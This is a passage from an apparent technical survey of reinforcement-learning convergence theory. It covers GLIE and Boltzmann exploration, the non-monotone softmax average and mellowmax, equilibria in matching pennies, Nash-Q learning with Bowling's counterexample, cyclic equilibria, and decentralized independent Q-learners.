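The policy is uniform at inverse temperature β = 0 and approaches the greedy policy as β grows. Singh and colleagues set β = ln n(s) / C(s), where C(s) is the gap between the highest and lowest entries for state s. The worst action is then n(s) times less likely than the best, so its probability is at least 1/(m n(s)), and the sum is again infinite. If rewards are bounded, C(s) is too, so β tends to infinity and the policy becomes greedy. This schedule explores promising actions more than ε-greedy does. After 10,000 visits the worst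 action is 10,000 times less likely than the best, but an action halfway between them in value is only 100 times less likely.

A Boltzmann policy with a fixed β tries every action forever but never becomes greedy, so it is not GLIE. If two actions have true values of 1.00 and 0.95 and β = 10, an agent with an exact Q-table still takes the worse action 38% of the time. Singh and colleagues call this persistent exploration, and an ε-greedy policy with a fixed ε is another example. With such a policy, an agent can keep adapting when the environment changes, which is useful if other agents are still learning. However, the convergence proofs also need step sizes that shrink to zero, so the agent eventually learns almost nothing from its exploration.

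### Which updates need a greedy limit

Ordinary Q-learning converges to the optimal values even if the policy never becomes greedy. With a GLIE policy (greedy in the limit with infinite exploration), the agent's behaviour also converges to optimal.

SARSA, which updates with the value of the agent's next action, reaches the optimal values only if the policy becomes greedy in the limit. In a three-state example by Singh and colleagues with γ = 0.9, one action is worth 75.8 and the alternative 74.9 if the agent never explores. If half of its actions are exploratory, the first is worth 58.6 and the alternative 58.8, because the first leads to a state where a random choice can lower the return. A SARSA agent that keeps exploring learns the values of its exploring policy, which can favour a different action from the optimal one.

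With a fixed ε, SARSA still converges to a single table. On average, it values the next state at (1 − ε) times the maximum entry plus ε times the mean. This average is monotone and never changes by more than the largest change in an entry. The resulting values can be far from optimal, though. If the entries in each state differ by at most 2 and ε = 0.1, the average is up to 0.2 below the maximum. With γ = 0.95, the earlier bound for errors that never fade then allows a final error of up to 3.8.

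Proving how fast such learners converge is harder. *A Minimal-Assumption Analysis of Q-Learning with Time-Varying Policies* notes that existing finite-time results for SARSA require the policy to change only gradually with the table. A nearly greedy policy changes abruptly when one entry overtakes another, so those results do not guarantee convergence to the optimal values. The paper analyzes Q-learning with a mixture of random and Boltzmann choices. It does not cover ε-greedy policies, for which, according to the paper, no finite-time analysis is known.

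### The Boltzmann average is not monotone

SARSA with a Boltzmann policy values the next state, on average, at Σᵢ πᵢ xᵢ, where the xᵢ are the state's entries and the πᵢ are their Boltzmann probabilities. Mean-field learners use the same average. With β = 1, the average is 0.985 for the entries (1, −5) and 0.762 for (1, −1). Raising the second entry lowers the average because the agent then takes the worse action 12% of the time instead of 0.25%.

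The derivative of the average with respect to xᵢ is

πᵢ (1 + β (xᵢ − average)).

Raising an entry increases the softmax average directly, but it also makes the agent choose that action more often, which lowers the average if the entry is below it. When the entry is more than 1/β below the average, the second effect is larger and the average falls. The squeeze proof requires a monotone map, so it fails here. For example, with β = 1, if one entry is 1 and the other lies between −5 and −1, the average is 0.985 at the lower bounds and 0.762 at the upper bounds, so the lower bounds on the entries no longer give a lower bound on the average.

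The contraction proof can fail too. Adding r to every entry adds r to the average, so the average's derivatives with respect to the entries sum to 1. If one derivative is negative, the others sum to more than 1, and the average can change by more than any entry did. With two actions, it can change by up to about 1.2 times the largest change in an entry, whatever β is. The discounted update is then still a contraction when γ is below about 0.83, but may not be when γ is larger. With more actions, the factor can be larger than 1.2.

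Asadi and Littman (2016), in *An Alternative Softmax Operator for Reinforcement Learning*, published what they believe is the first example in which this average produces two fixed points. The example has two states, two actions and γ = 0.98. When they ran SARSA on it with β = 16.55 and a constant step size of 0.1, the estimates never settled. They attribute this to noise pushing the estimates back and forth between the two fixed points.

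A one-state example shows how two stable fixed points can arise. An agent can leave, which earns 1 and ends the episode, or stay, which earns 0.06 and returns it to the same state. With γ = 0.98, staying forever is worth 0.06/0.02 = 3. With β = 5, if the table's value for staying is 3.00, the agent almost never leaves, so staying is in fact worth 3.00. If the table's value is 1.10, the agent leaves on 37% of its steps and rarely collects the small reward for long, so staying is in fact worth only 1.10. A third fixed point, near 1.60, is unstable. An ordinary Q-learner would reach 3.00 from any starting table.

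A GLIE schedule removes the problem in the limit, because the Boltzmann average approaches the maximum as β grows. For two actions, the average is below the maximum by at most 0.28/β. This shortfall is the error term cₜ that goes to zero in the lemma that Singh and colleagues use. It may shrink very slowly, since β grows only logarithmically with the number of visits. If the gap C(s) stays at 1, β is 13.8 after a million visits, and the shortfall can be up to 0.02.

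Replacing the average also works. Asadi and Littman propose mellowmax, ln( (1/m) Σᵢ exp(ωxᵢ) ) / ω, where a larger ω brings the result closer to the maximum. Its derivative with respect to each entry is a Boltzmann probability, which is never negative, so mellowmax is monotone and never changes by more than the largest change in an entry. With ω = 1, raising the second entry of (1, −5) to −1 raises mellowmax from 0.31 to 0.43. According to *Revisiting the Softmax Bellman Operator* (2018), mellowmax does not directly define a policy, so the agent must solve numerically for a suitable temperature in each state. Another approach is to reward the agent for the randomness of its policy. *Convergence Theorems for Entropy-Regularized and Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves that the Bellman map for this modified objective is a monotone contraction. Its fixed point gives the optimal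 values for that objective, not the original one.

### Matching pennies

A policy that becomes greedy in the limit can conflict with equilibrium when an agent has opponents. In matching pennies, two agents each show heads or tails. The matcher gets 1 if the coins agree, the other agent gets 1 if they differ, and the loser gets 0. In the only Nash equilibrium, each agent shows heads with probability 1/2. If the matcher favoured heads, the other agent would always show tails, and the matcher would then do better with tails.

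Suppose both agents follow GLIE policies and their tables converge. If each table has a clear best action, each agent ends up showing one side almost always, and the loser would gain almost 1 by switching. Its exploration would eventually reveal this, so the tables could not have converged there. The only other possibility is a tie, with both actions worth 0.5. A greedy agent then has no reason to mix evenly, as with the two agents at the free cell. *Convergence and stability of Q-learning in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which proves convergence for a two-level learner with a GLIE policy, avoids ties by assuming that each state has a unique best entry.

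Leslie and Collins (2002) point out in *Convergent Multiple-Timescales Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Normal Form Games* that ties between action values arise in every equilibrium in which an agent mixes actions. The maximum also jumps from one action to another, so Q-tables estimated from samples rarely produce a mixed policy.

Wunder, Littman and Babes (2010), in *Classes of Multiagent Q-learning Dynamics with ε-greedy Exploration*, studied what ε-greedy learners do instead, using an idealised model with a fixed ε and infinitely small steps. In matching pennies, each agent's Q-values approach a tie, and the agents keep switching their greedy actions forever, in proportions that approach the equilibrium mixture. In other games without a pure equilibrium (one in which each agent plays a single action), the agents never settle even in this sense.

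In one such game, a parent can spoil or punish and a child can behave or misbehave. Both get higher rewards than at the equilibrium when the parent spoils a child who behaves, so the learners drift toward that outcome. The child then learns that misbehaving brings an even higher reward, the parent switches to punishment, both players' values fall and the cycle starts again.

Greedy learning suits games with pure equilibria better, though it can still cycle in them, as Wunder and colleagues show for the Prisoner's Dilemma. *Convergent Learning Algorithms for Unknown Reward Games* (Chapman, Leslie and colleagues) gives conditions under which Q-learners with modified ε-greedy policies reach a Nash equilibrium in potential games. In these games a single function tracks every agent's gain from changing its action, and a pure equilibrium always exists.

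### Equilibria of agents that choose noisily

If agents keep a fixed temperature T = 1/β, their natural resting point is a quantal response equilibrium, also called a Nash distribution. Each agent's policy is then the Boltzmann response to the others:

πᵢ(a) = exp(rᵢ(a, π₋ᵢ)/T) / Σ_b exp(rᵢ(b, π₋ᵢ)/T),

where rᵢ(a, π₋ᵢ) is agent i's expected reward for action a when the others follow π₋ᵢ. In matching pennies this equilibrium is an even mixture at every temperature, so it coincides with the Nash equilibrium.

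The Nash equilibrium and the quantal response equilibrium differ when the game is less symmetric. Suppose the matcher earns 4 instead of 1 when both coins show heads. In the Nash equilibrium, the matcher still shows heads 50% of the time, and the other agent shows heads 20% of the time. In the quantal response equilibrium at T = 1, the matcher shows heads 72% of the time and the other agent 39%. At T = 0.1 these figures are 57% and 21%, and both percentages approach their Nash values as T falls to 0.

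A quantal response equilibrium is an approximate Nash equilibrium because an agent loses only a limited amount of reward by acting randomly. *How Learning Selects Equilibria and When It Leads to Collusion* (2026) bounds this loss by T ln(m)/(1 − γ) for agents with m actions, temperature T and discount factor γ. For a one-shot game with six actions and T = 0.1, the bound is 0.18. With γ = 0.95 it rises to 3.6, so more patient agents need a much lower temperature for the same guarantee.

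### Individual Q-learning

Leslie and Collins (2005), in *Individual Q-learning in normal form games*, show that value-based learners playing a one-shot game repeatedly cannot generally play a Nash equilibrium, but can reach a Nash distribution if they respond smoothly to their values. In their algorithm, each agent sees only its own rewards, follows a Boltzmann policy and divides its step size by the probability of the action it took. An action taken one time in ten therefore gets a step ten times as large, so every action's value is updated at the same average rate. The policies converge to a Nash distribution with probability 1 in two-player games that are zero-sum or give both players the same reward.

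Convergence can fail with more players. In three-player matching pennies, the first player wants to match the second, the second wants to match the third, and the third wants to differ from the first. Leslie and Collins explain in their earlier paper that the game's only Nash distribution is unstable at some temperatures, so learners that all adapt at the same rate almost surely do not converge to it. They converge if each player learns at a different rate.

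*Generalized Individual Q-learning for Polymatrix Games with Partial Observations* (Donmez and Sayin, 2024) extends these results, proving convergence for any number of agents if each agent's reward is a sum over pairwise games and the whole game is either zero-sum or a potential game. The agents see the actions of some neighbours and learn the combined effect of the rest from their own rewards. They converge whichever neighbours' actions they see, and in simulations they converge faster when they see more. They must know the payoffs of their pairwise games with the neighbours they see, which the original algorithm does not require.

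*Last-Iterate Convergence of Payoff-Based Independent Learning in Zero-Sum Stochastic Games* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) bounds the number of samples that two players need in a repeated zero-sum one-shot game. As the error ε shrinks, the bound grows like 1/ε for a Nash distribution and like 1/ε⁸ for a Nash equilibrium. Halving the error doubles the first bound and multiplies the second by 256.

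More exploration makes convergence easier to guarantee. *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Competition* (2021) proves that in networks of competitive games, any positive amount of exploration by every agent leads to a unique quantal response equilibrium. *Asymptotic Convergence and Performance of Multi-Agent Q-Learning Dynamics* (2023) shows that enough exploration produces a unique equilibrium in any game, but that agents can sometimes earn more in total if they never converge.

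Leonte, Hussain and colleagues (2025), in *Convergence and Connectivity*, calculate how much exploration is enough for convergence when every pair of neighbours in a network plays the same game. A continuous-time version of Q-learning converges to a unique quantal response equilibrium if every agent's temperature exceeds δρ. Here δ measures how closely two neighbours' interests align, and is 0 when they are exactly opposed. The factor ρ measures how connected the network is. If all agents have the same number of neighbours, ρ is that number. For twenty agents, ρ is 4 if each has four neighbours and 19 if everyone interacts with everyone.

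This condition can require a lot of exploration. Suppose each agent chooses between two actions and earns 1 for every neighbour who makes the same choice, which gives δ = 2. With four neighbours, the temperature must exceed 8, but the two actions' rewards can differ by at most 4, so no agent takes its better action more than 62% of the time. The limit is the same with 19 neighbours because the largest possible reward difference and the required temperature grow in proportion. In simulations, however, Leonte and colleagues saw as many as 200 agents converge in sparse networks at low exploration rates. Their network describes whose actions affect whose rewards, which may differ from who can see whom.

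## Nash-Q learning: updating toward the equilibrium of each stage game

An agent that sees everyone's actions and rewards can treat the current Q-values at each state as the payoffs of a one-shot game, called the stage game. It can then compute a Nash equilibrium of that game and update toward the equilibrium's value, whereas ordinary Q-learning updates toward the maximum Q-value.

### Minimax-Q

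Littman's minimax-Q (1994) does this for two agents with exactly opposed rewards. The agent keeps a table Q(s, a, o), where a is its own action and o is its opponent's. After receiving reward r and arriving in state s′, it updates

The agent updates its Q-values by Q(s, a, o) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a, o) + α [ r + γ V(s′) ], where V(s′) = max_π min_o′ Σₐ′ π(a′) Q(s′, a′, o′).

V(s′) is the highest average payoff that the agent can guarantee by mixing its actions with probabilities π, whatever the opponent does. The opponent's payoffs are the agent's with the sign reversed, so the agent needs only one table. The stage game may have several equilibria, but they all give the agent this value, so it doesn't matter which one the agent computes.

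If every entry in the payoff table changes by at most d, the value also changes by at most d. The agent's old mixture still guarantees at least the old value minus d, so the new value cannot be lower than that. Swapping the two tables in this argument shows that the value cannot rise by more than d either. For example, if the agent's payoffs are 2 and 1 when the actions match and 0 otherwise, the value is 0.667. Raising the 2 to 2.2 raises the value to 0.688. Discounting then makes the update map a contraction, and the single-learner proof carries over. The map is also monotone, because raising a payoff never lowers what the agent can guarantee.

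### The Nash-Q update

Hu and Wellman (1998), in *Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, extended the idea to agents with any rewards. The agent can no longer infer the others' payoffs from its own, so it keeps a table Qⱼ(s, a₁, …, aₙ) for every agent j, including itself. Each step of Nash-Q learning then works as follows:

1. In state s, every agent chooses an action, by any rule that keeps exploring.
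2. Each agent observes the joint action a, every agent's reward rⱼ and the next state s′.
3. It reads off the stage game at s′, in which agent j's payoff for a joint action a′ is Qⱼ(s′, a′).
4. It computes a Nash equilibrium of that game and each agent's expected payoff in it, Nashⱼ(s′).
5. For every agent j, it updates Qⱼ(s, a) ← (1 − α) Qⱼ(s, a) + α [ rⱼ + γ Nashⱼ(s′) ].

Suppose that in s′ two agents stand beside a crate. Each gets 1 if both lift, an agent that lifts alone gets 0, and an agent that leaves gets 0.4 from another job. Both lifting and both leaving are equilibria. With an old entry of 0.50, a reward of 0, γ = 0.9 and α = 0.1, the entry moves to 0.54 if the agents use the lifting equilibrium and to 0.486 if they use the leaving one.

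The agents do not need to send each other their Q-tables, because agents that run the same algorithm on the same observations end up with the same estimates (Zehfroosh and Tanner, 2020, *PAC Reinforcement Learning Algorithm for General-Sum Markov Games*). But each agent must see the full state, all actions and all rewards, and an agent with a fixed radius cannot see the states, actions or rewards of agents outside that radius.

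Each agent must also store a joint-action table for every agent, so with twenty agents Nash-Q needs twenty times as much storage as a single joint-action learner. Computing the equilibrium is also hard. *Partial-Information Q-Learning for General Two-Player Stochastic Games* (2023) suggests the Lemke-Howson algorithm, a standard method for two-player games whose running time can grow exponentially with the number of actions. Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2026), in *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems*, ran Nash-Q on eight small benchmark games with two or three agents. It finished only on a repeated matrix game and exceeded the 96-hour time limit on the others.

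### The condition on stage games

Hu and Wellman (2003), in *Nash Q-Learning for General-Sum Stochastic Games*, prove that the tables converge to Nash Q-values with probability 1. They assume infinite exploration of every joint action in every state and the usual step sizes. They also assume that one of two things holds throughout learning:

- Every stage game has a global optimum, and the agents always update with its payoffs.
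- Every stage game has a saddle point, and the agents always update with its payoffs.

A global optimum is a joint strategy that gives every agent its highest possible payoff in the stage game. A saddle point is a Nash equilibrium in which no agent's payoff falls if the other agents deviate. At the crate, "both lift" is a global optimum. "Both leave" is a saddle point, because an agent that leaves gets 0.4 whatever its partner does. Many games have neither, including the earlier game of two agents at a free cell. No outcome of that game gives both agents their highest payoff, and in every equilibrium one agent can lower the other's payoff by entering more often.

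At a global optimum, agent j's Nash value is the largest entry of its own table for that state, so its update is ordinary Q-learning by an agent that controls everyone's actions. At a saddle point, agent j's Nash value is the most it can guarantee on its own, as in minimax-Q. Neither value can change by more than the largest change in any table entry, so the update map is a contraction. The equilibrium need not be unique, because all global optima of a stage game give each agent the same payoff, and so do all its saddle points.

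Two kinds of games meet the condition automatically. If all agents share one reward and start with identical tables, their tables stay identical and the highest entry is always a global optimum. If two agents have opposed rewards and start with opposed tables, every stage game has a saddle point. Outside these cases, the condition is hard to meet. If two agents have two actions each and their payoffs are independent random numbers, their highest payoffs fall on the same joint action one time in four. In a game with ten states, the chance that this happens in every state is about one in a million.

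Even when agents share rewards, they may not play an equilibrium after their values converge. Zehfroosh and Tanner note that if there are several equilibria, each agent may choose a different one. For example, one agent may head for the northern crate while the other heads for the southern one.

### How a small error changes the selected value

An arbitrary rule for choosing equilibria can break the proof even when rewards are shared. Suppose two agents have two actions each. Both get a if they both choose their first action, b = 10 if they both choose their second, and 0 otherwise. They check joint actions in order and use the first equilibrium they find.

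At a = 0.01, both agents choosing the first action is an equilibrium, because an agent that deviated alone would get 0. The rule returns 0.01. At a = −0.01, an agent would rather deviate and get 0, so the only equilibrium is the one worth 10. An error of 0.02 in a therefore changes the output by 9.99, about 500 times as much, and the rule is not continuous. If the agents always use the global optimum, the rule returns 10 in both cases.

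This can prevent convergence altogether. Suppose the reward for the first pair of actions is noisy and its true mean is 0. With step sizes of 1/n, the estimate of a is a running average, which changes sign infinitely often. If γ = 0.9, an action that leads to this state has targets near 0 during some long stretches and near 9 during others, so its Q-value never settles. The error cₜ in the lemma of Singh and colleagues therefore does not go to zero.

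Agents must also use the same rule to select an equilibrium. Rawat notes that updates can diverge when agents select different equilibria. At the crate, an agent that assumes the lifting equilibrium updates its entry to 0.54, while a partner that assumes the leaving equilibrium updates its copy of the same entry to 0.486. The two agents then compute equilibria of different games.

### Bowling's counterexample

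The 1998 version of the theorem allowed some stage games to have a global optimum and others a saddle point. Its proof relied on a lemma that the update map is a contraction toward the Nash Q-values. In *Convergence Problems of General-Sum Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, Bowling (2000) found a game in which the lemma is false. The game starts in a state with no choices and no reward, moves to a state where two agents each choose A or B, and then ends. The table below gives the two agents' payoffs in the middle state, with Bowling's parameter ε set to 0.1.

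| Actions of agents 1 and 2 | True Nash Q-values | Estimated Q-values |
|---|---|---|
| A, A | 1.0, 1.0 | 1.1, 1.1 |
| A, B | 0.8, 1.1 | 0.9, 1.0 |
| B, A | 1.1, 0.8 | 1.0, 0.9 |
| B, B | 0.9, 0.9 | 0.8, 0.8 |

Every estimate is wrong by 0.1. Under the true values, B is better for each agent whatever the other does, so both choose B and get 0.9, an equilibrium that is a saddle point. Under the estimates, A is always better, so both choose A and get 1.1, which is a global optimum. With γ = 0.9, the target for the starting state is 0.99 when it should be 0.81. The update has therefore produced an error of 0.18 from estimates that were off by 0.1, while a contraction with factor 0.9 would allow at most 0.09.

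The example refutes the lemma, but Nash-Q still converges in this game. The entries in the middle state are averages of rewards alone, so they converge to their true values, and the entries in the starting state then converge too. In longer games, however, the entries of each stage game depend on later values, and without the lemma the proof does not show that the errors shrink.

Hu and Wellman's original proof missed the case where the estimated game has a global optimum and the true game has a saddle point. Swapping the table's two columns produces a failure in the opposite direction. Bowling's repair requires that the estimated and true stage games all have global optima or all have saddle points, and the 2003 theorem adopts a restriction of this kind.

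Bowling doubts that the repaired theorem gives a real guarantee. One update can turn a table that satisfies the condition into one that does not, and the agents would have to know in advance which property the unknown Nash Q-values have. Some games avoid the difficulty, including those with shared rewards and those that the agents can solve by repeatedly discarding any action that is always worse than another.

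### Two grid games

Hu and Wellman tested Nash-Q on two games that violate the condition. In each game, two agents start in the bottom corners of a three-by-three grid and move one cell at a time. If both try to enter the same cell, they stay where they were, unless the cell is a goal they share. The game ends when either agent reaches its goal. In the crossing game, each agent must reach the opposite top corner. In the shared-goal game, both must reach the top middle cell, and a move up from either starting corner succeeds only half the time.

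In the crossing game, both agents can take shortest paths of four moves without colliding. Every equilibrium gives both agents their best outcome, and all equilibria have the same Q-values. In the shared-goal game, the sure route runs through the bottom middle cell and takes three moves, but the agents collide if both take it. At an equilibrium, one agent takes the sure route and the other tries to move up.

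The table below gives the Nash Q-values at the start of the shared-goal game when the left agent takes the sure route. It uses the settings that Zehfroosh and Tanner later chose, a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and γ = 0.8.

| | Right agent moves left | Right agent moves up |
|---|---|---|
| Left agent moves right | 0.51, 0.26 | 0.64, 0.32 |
| Left agent moves up | 0.32, 0.64 | 0.45, 0.38 |

The top right cell is the only equilibrium. It is not a global optimum, because the right agent would get 0.64 in the bottom left cell. It is not a saddle point either, because the left agent's payoff falls from 0.64 to 0.51 if the right agent moves left and they collide.

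Stage games in both grids violated the condition during learning, but Nash-Q always converged in the crossing game, so the condition, though sufficient for convergence, is not necessary. Nash-Q sometimes failed to converge in the shared-goal game, where Hu and Wellman count three different sets of equilibrium Q-values. Zehfroosh and Tanner, who count only two equilibrium strategies there, give the reported success rate as 79%. Hu and Wellman also found that pairs of Nash-Q learners were more likely to reach a jointly optimal path than pairs of ordinary Q-learners, and that both agents did better if at least one used Nash-Q.

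Zehfroosh and Tanner repeated the two games with Delayed Nash-Q, a variant that starts every entry at the highest possible value, which is 5 with these settings. After the agents have tried a joint action 50 times in a state, it averages the 50 targets and changes the entry only if the average is clearly lower. It reached an equilibrium in all 50 runs of each game, after an average of 445,640 steps in the crossing game and 485,460 in the shared-goal game. An algorithm that succeeds 79% of the time would have a probability below 1 in 100,000 of succeeding in all 50 runs, so the improvement is very unlikely to be due to chance.

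Their theorem does not explain this result. It assumes the same condition on stage games, which fails here, and it requires far more than 50 tries per update, tens of thousands even on a generous reading of the settings. Its bound on the number of steps with poor play grows like |S||A₁||A₂|/(ε⁴(1−γ)⁸), where |S|, |A₁| and |A₂| are the numbers of states and of each agent's actions. With 72 states, four actions each and ε = 0.06, this expression is about 35 trillion. Their two games are also very small, so the experiment gives little evidence about larger ones.

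### When Q-values do not determine the equilibrium

So far the difficulty has been making the Q-values converge. But in *Cyclic Equilibria in Markov Games*, Zinkevich, Greenwald and Littman (2005) show that in some games even exact Nash Q-values are not enough to find the equilibrium. In their example, Player 1 decides in state 1 and Player 2 decides in state 2. Each can keep the turn or send it to the other player. The discount factor γ is 3/4.

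| Move | Player 1's reward | Player 2's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 keeps | 1 | 0 |
| Player 1 sends | 0 | 3 |
| Player 2 keeps | 3 | 1 |
| Player 2 sends | 0 | 0 |

No pair of fixed choices is an equilibrium. If Player 1 always sends, Player 2 does better by sending too, since the turn comes back and Player 2 earns another 3. Player 1 then prefers to keep, which makes Player 2 prefer to keep, which makes Player 1 prefer to send again. In the only stationary equilibrium, Player 1 sends with probability 2/3 and Player 2 sends with probability 5/12.

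At that equilibrium, keeping and sending are each worth exactly 4 to the player who decides, so any mixture of the two actions is an equilibrium of the stage game. The Q-table therefore does not determine the equilibrium probability of 2/3. If Player 2 gets 0.25 instead of 0 when Player 1 keeps and when Player 2 sends, every Nash Q-value stays the same, but Player 1 must send with probability 1/2. An algorithm that derives its policy from Q-values alone would return the same policy for both games and be wrong in at least one. Zinkevich and colleagues prove that every game of this type has a counterpart with the same Q-values but a different equilibrium policy.

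They also studied value iteration, which applies the update map repeatedly with known rewards and transitions. Starting from zero, it never converges to the equilibrium values in this game, whichever equilibrium of each stage game the algorithm selects. Since value iteration has no sampling noise, better exploration or step sizes cannot fix the problem. Hu and Wellman's condition must fail at some point during the iteration, because otherwise the values would converge.

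Value iteration does find a cyclic equilibrium, a fixed sequence of policies that the agents repeat forever and from which no agent gains by deviating at any point. Zinkevich and colleagues prove this for every game of this type, provided the algorithm always selects the correlated equilibrium with the highest total payoff. In a correlated equilibrium, a referee recommends a joint action and no agent gains by ignoring the recommendation.

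They then generated random games with deterministic transitions and γ = 0.75. In 99.99% of the games in which players took turns, value iteration reached a stationary policy or a cycle of at most 100 policies. About half of the games in which it failed to reach a stationary equilibrium had no deterministic one. Failure was more common when players moved simultaneously. In 26% of simultaneous-move games with ten states and three actions, none of the selection rules tested reached a stationary equilibrium, but the highest-total rule still found a cycle about 99% of the time. To follow such a cycle, an agent must keep track of its position in it, which a policy based only on the current state cannot do.

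*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) combines this result with a 2023 proof by Daskalakis and colleagues that computing even a weaker kind of stationary equilibrium, the coarse correlated equilibrium, is PPAD-hard. An efficient method for that problem would also compute Nash equilibria efficiently in every two-player one-shot game, which nobody knows how to do. The paper concludes that the dynamic programming behind single-agent reinforcement learning has no counterpart for stochastic games with general rewards.

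### Attempts to weaken the condition

Recent work still relies on the condition. *Reinforcement Learning for Finite Space Mean-Field Type Games* (2024), which studies games between large coalitions, assumes that either every stage game has a global optimum or every stage game has a saddle point, and calls this assumption classical. *Multi-Agent Advisor Q-Learning* (2021) makes a similar assumption to prove that learners converge even when the advisors guiding their exploration are adversarial. *Decentralized Optimal Equilibrium Learning in Stochastic Games via Single-bit Feedback* (2026) describes Hu and Wellman's assumptions as restrictive.

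*Model and Reinforcement Learning for Markov Games with Risk Preferences* (2019) generalizes the condition to mixed points, where some agents get their highest payoff and the rest have the saddle-point property. A proof based on this condition covers more games, but each agent must keep the same property in every stage game. In Bowling's example, both agents switch from one property to the other, and the update then magnifies the error.

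Adalat and colleagues go further for games that end after a fixed maximum number of steps. They include the number of steps left in the state. Entries for the last step do not depend on later values, so they converge as ordinary averages of final payoffs. If the value of the selected equilibrium is continuous at those limits, meaning that small errors in the stage game cause only small errors in the value, then the targets one step earlier also converge. The same reasoning applies at each earlier step, back to the first. The proof needs no contraction, because an error can pass through only as many updates as the game has steps.

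The value must be continuous only at the true stage game of each state the agents can reach, not at every stage game they meet while learning. This condition holds if all equilibria of the true stage game give the same payoffs. In the limit, no agent can gain by deviating from the learned policies, though the policies may keep switching between equilibria with equal payoffs.

Bowling's game satisfies this condition because each agent has one clearly better action in the true stage game. The shared-payoff game with a = 0.01 also satisfies it, even if the agents use the first equilibrium they find, but they then receive 0.01 instead of 10. The first-equilibrium rule fails only if the true value of a is exactly 0.

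Symmetric games can still make the learning targets unstable. Adalat and colleagues select the equilibrium with the highest total payoff and break ties by the highest minimum payoff. In the shared-goal grid game with three steps left and no discounting, one equilibrium gives the agents a 100% and a 50% chance of reaching the goal, and the other gives them the same chances in reverse. The two tie on both criteria, so tiny estimation errors determine which one is selected. Each agent's target for any action that leads to this state can then keep jumping between 1 and 0.5.

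The theorem also depends on the game having a fixed end. In the game of keeping and sending, working backwards from the last step is the same calculation as value iteration, so the best choices vary with the number of steps left and do not settle into a stationary policy, however long the game lasts.

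## Independent learners that do not see each other's actions

Independent learners avoid the joint-action tables and equilibrium computations of Nash-Q. The learners in this section see the full state but not the other agents' actions or rewards, so the convergence proof for single-agent Q-learning no longer applies when the other agents are also learning.

### The map changes as the other agent learns

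Suppose two agents repeatedly choose between actions A and B in a game with one state and γ = 0. Each gets 10 if both choose A, 5 if both choose B and 0 if they differ. If one agent chooses A 60% of the time, A is worth 6 to the other and B is worth 2. If the first agent later chooses A only 20% of the time, A is worth 2 and B is worth 4. B becomes the better action when the first agent chooses A less than one third of the time.

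If the other agents follow fixed policies π₋ᵢ, agent i faces a one-agent problem with the Bellman map

F(q)(s, aᵢ) = E[ rᵢ(s, aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) + γ max_b q(s′, b) ].

The expectation averages over the others' actions a₋ᵢ and the next state s′. If the others' policies stayed fixed, Q-learning would converge to this map's only fixed point. In the example, that fixed point is (6, 2) for one policy of the other agent and (2, 4) for another. Tsitsiklis's proof requires a single F for the whole run because it measures every error as a distance from the same fixed point x*.

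The lemma of Singh and colleagues allows the map to change if the changes die out. Let x* be the fixed point for the other agent's limiting policy. The error term cₜ then measures how wrong the current targets are because the other agent's policy has not yet reached that limit. If that agent's probability of choosing A is still 0.05 away from its limit, the value of A is off by 0.5. So cₜ goes to zero if the other agent's policy converges. But that policy depends on the other agent's Q-table, which may not converge until the first agent's policy does, so a proof for independent learners has to avoid this circularity.

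### Exploration phases

Arslan and Yüksel (2015), in *Decentralized Q-Learning for Stochastic Teams and Games*, break the circle by keeping every policy fixed for long periods, called exploration phases. Each agent does the following:

1. It starts the phase with a deterministic policy, its baseline.
2. At each step it follows the baseline with probability 1 − ρ and picks a random action with probability ρ. It updates its table by ordinary Q-learning, with step sizes that start afresh in each phase.
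3. At the end of the phase, it keeps its baseline if the baseline's action is within δ of the best entry in every state.
4. Otherwise it still keeps the baseline with probability λ, called inertia. With probability 1 − λ it switches to a random policy among those within δ of the best in every state.

During a phase, no agent changes its policy, so each agent has a fixed F and the single-agent theorem applies. The theorem requires infinite exploration, which would hold in an endless phase if every state could be reached from every other by some sequence of joint actions. Under this condition, a long enough phase brings each agent's Q-table arbitrarily close to its fixed point with probability arbitrarily close to 1.

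The random actions distort what the other agents learn. If the partner's baseline is B and ρ = 0.1, the partner chooses A 5% of the time, so A is worth 0.5 and B is worth 4.75, instead of 0 and 5. With ρ = 0.8, the partner chooses A 40% of the time. A is then worth 4 and B is worth 3, so the agent would switch to A although B is the best reply to the partner's baseline. The tolerance δ stops an agent with two equally good actions from switching between them because of small estimation errors, but if δ is too large, the agent keeps policies that it should abandon. The theorem requires ρ and δ to be below thresholds that depend on the game, which the agents do not know.

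Inertia keeps the agents from switching simultaneously forever. Suppose one agent's baseline is A and the other's is B. Each agent's best reply is the other's current action, so if both always switched, they would swap actions after every phase and keep earning 0. With λ = 0.5, exactly one of them switches with probability 0.5 after each phase, which makes their actions match, so they reach an equilibrium in two phases on average. The two equilibria are equally likely, so half of the time they settle on B and earn 5 instead of 10.

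The same search works in any weakly acyclic game, meaning one in which a strict best-reply path leads from every combination of deterministic policies to an equilibrium. Along such a path, one agent at a time switches to a best reply that improves its reward starting from at least one state. Games with shared rewards and a shared discount factor are weakly acyclic, and so are suitable multi-step versions of potential games. Best replies may cycle as long as some path leads out of the cycle to an equilibrium. Matching pennies is not weakly acyclic because it has no deterministic equilibrium.

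From any starting point, the agents have some chance of following such a path to its end, because inertia can hold everyone still except the agent whose turn it is. If L is the length of the longest path they might need and p is the smallest chance, over all starting points, of completing the path, then the chance that they have not reached an equilibrium after n blocks of L phases is at most (1 − p)ⁿ, which tends to 0. Once they reach an equilibrium, they stay there as long as their estimates are accurate enough.

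Arslan and Yüksel give three versions of the guarantee, from weakest to strongest. If every phase is longer than some fixed length, the baselines form an equilibrium with probability at least 1 − ε in each phase after some point. If the phase lengths grow without limit, this probability tends to 1. If they grow fast enough, the baselines converge with probability 1 to a single equilibrium. All three apply to the agents' latest policies (last-iterate convergence), not to an average over past policies.

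This method can be very slow, because each phase requires every agent to solve a full one-agent learning problem. With twenty agents that all want to switch and λ = 0.5, the chance that a particular agent is the only one to switch is about one in a million. The agents must also start and end their phases together.

### Slower values in zero-sum games

Sayin, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Decentralized Q-Learning in Zero-sum Markov Games*, regard those common phases as a form of coordination and avoid them. Their algorithm is for two agents with exactly opposed rewards, who do not need to know that the rewards are opposed. Each agent keeps a local table qᵢ(s, a) and a separate estimate vᵢ(s) of the value of each state. After taking action a in state s, receiving reward r and arriving in s′, it updates

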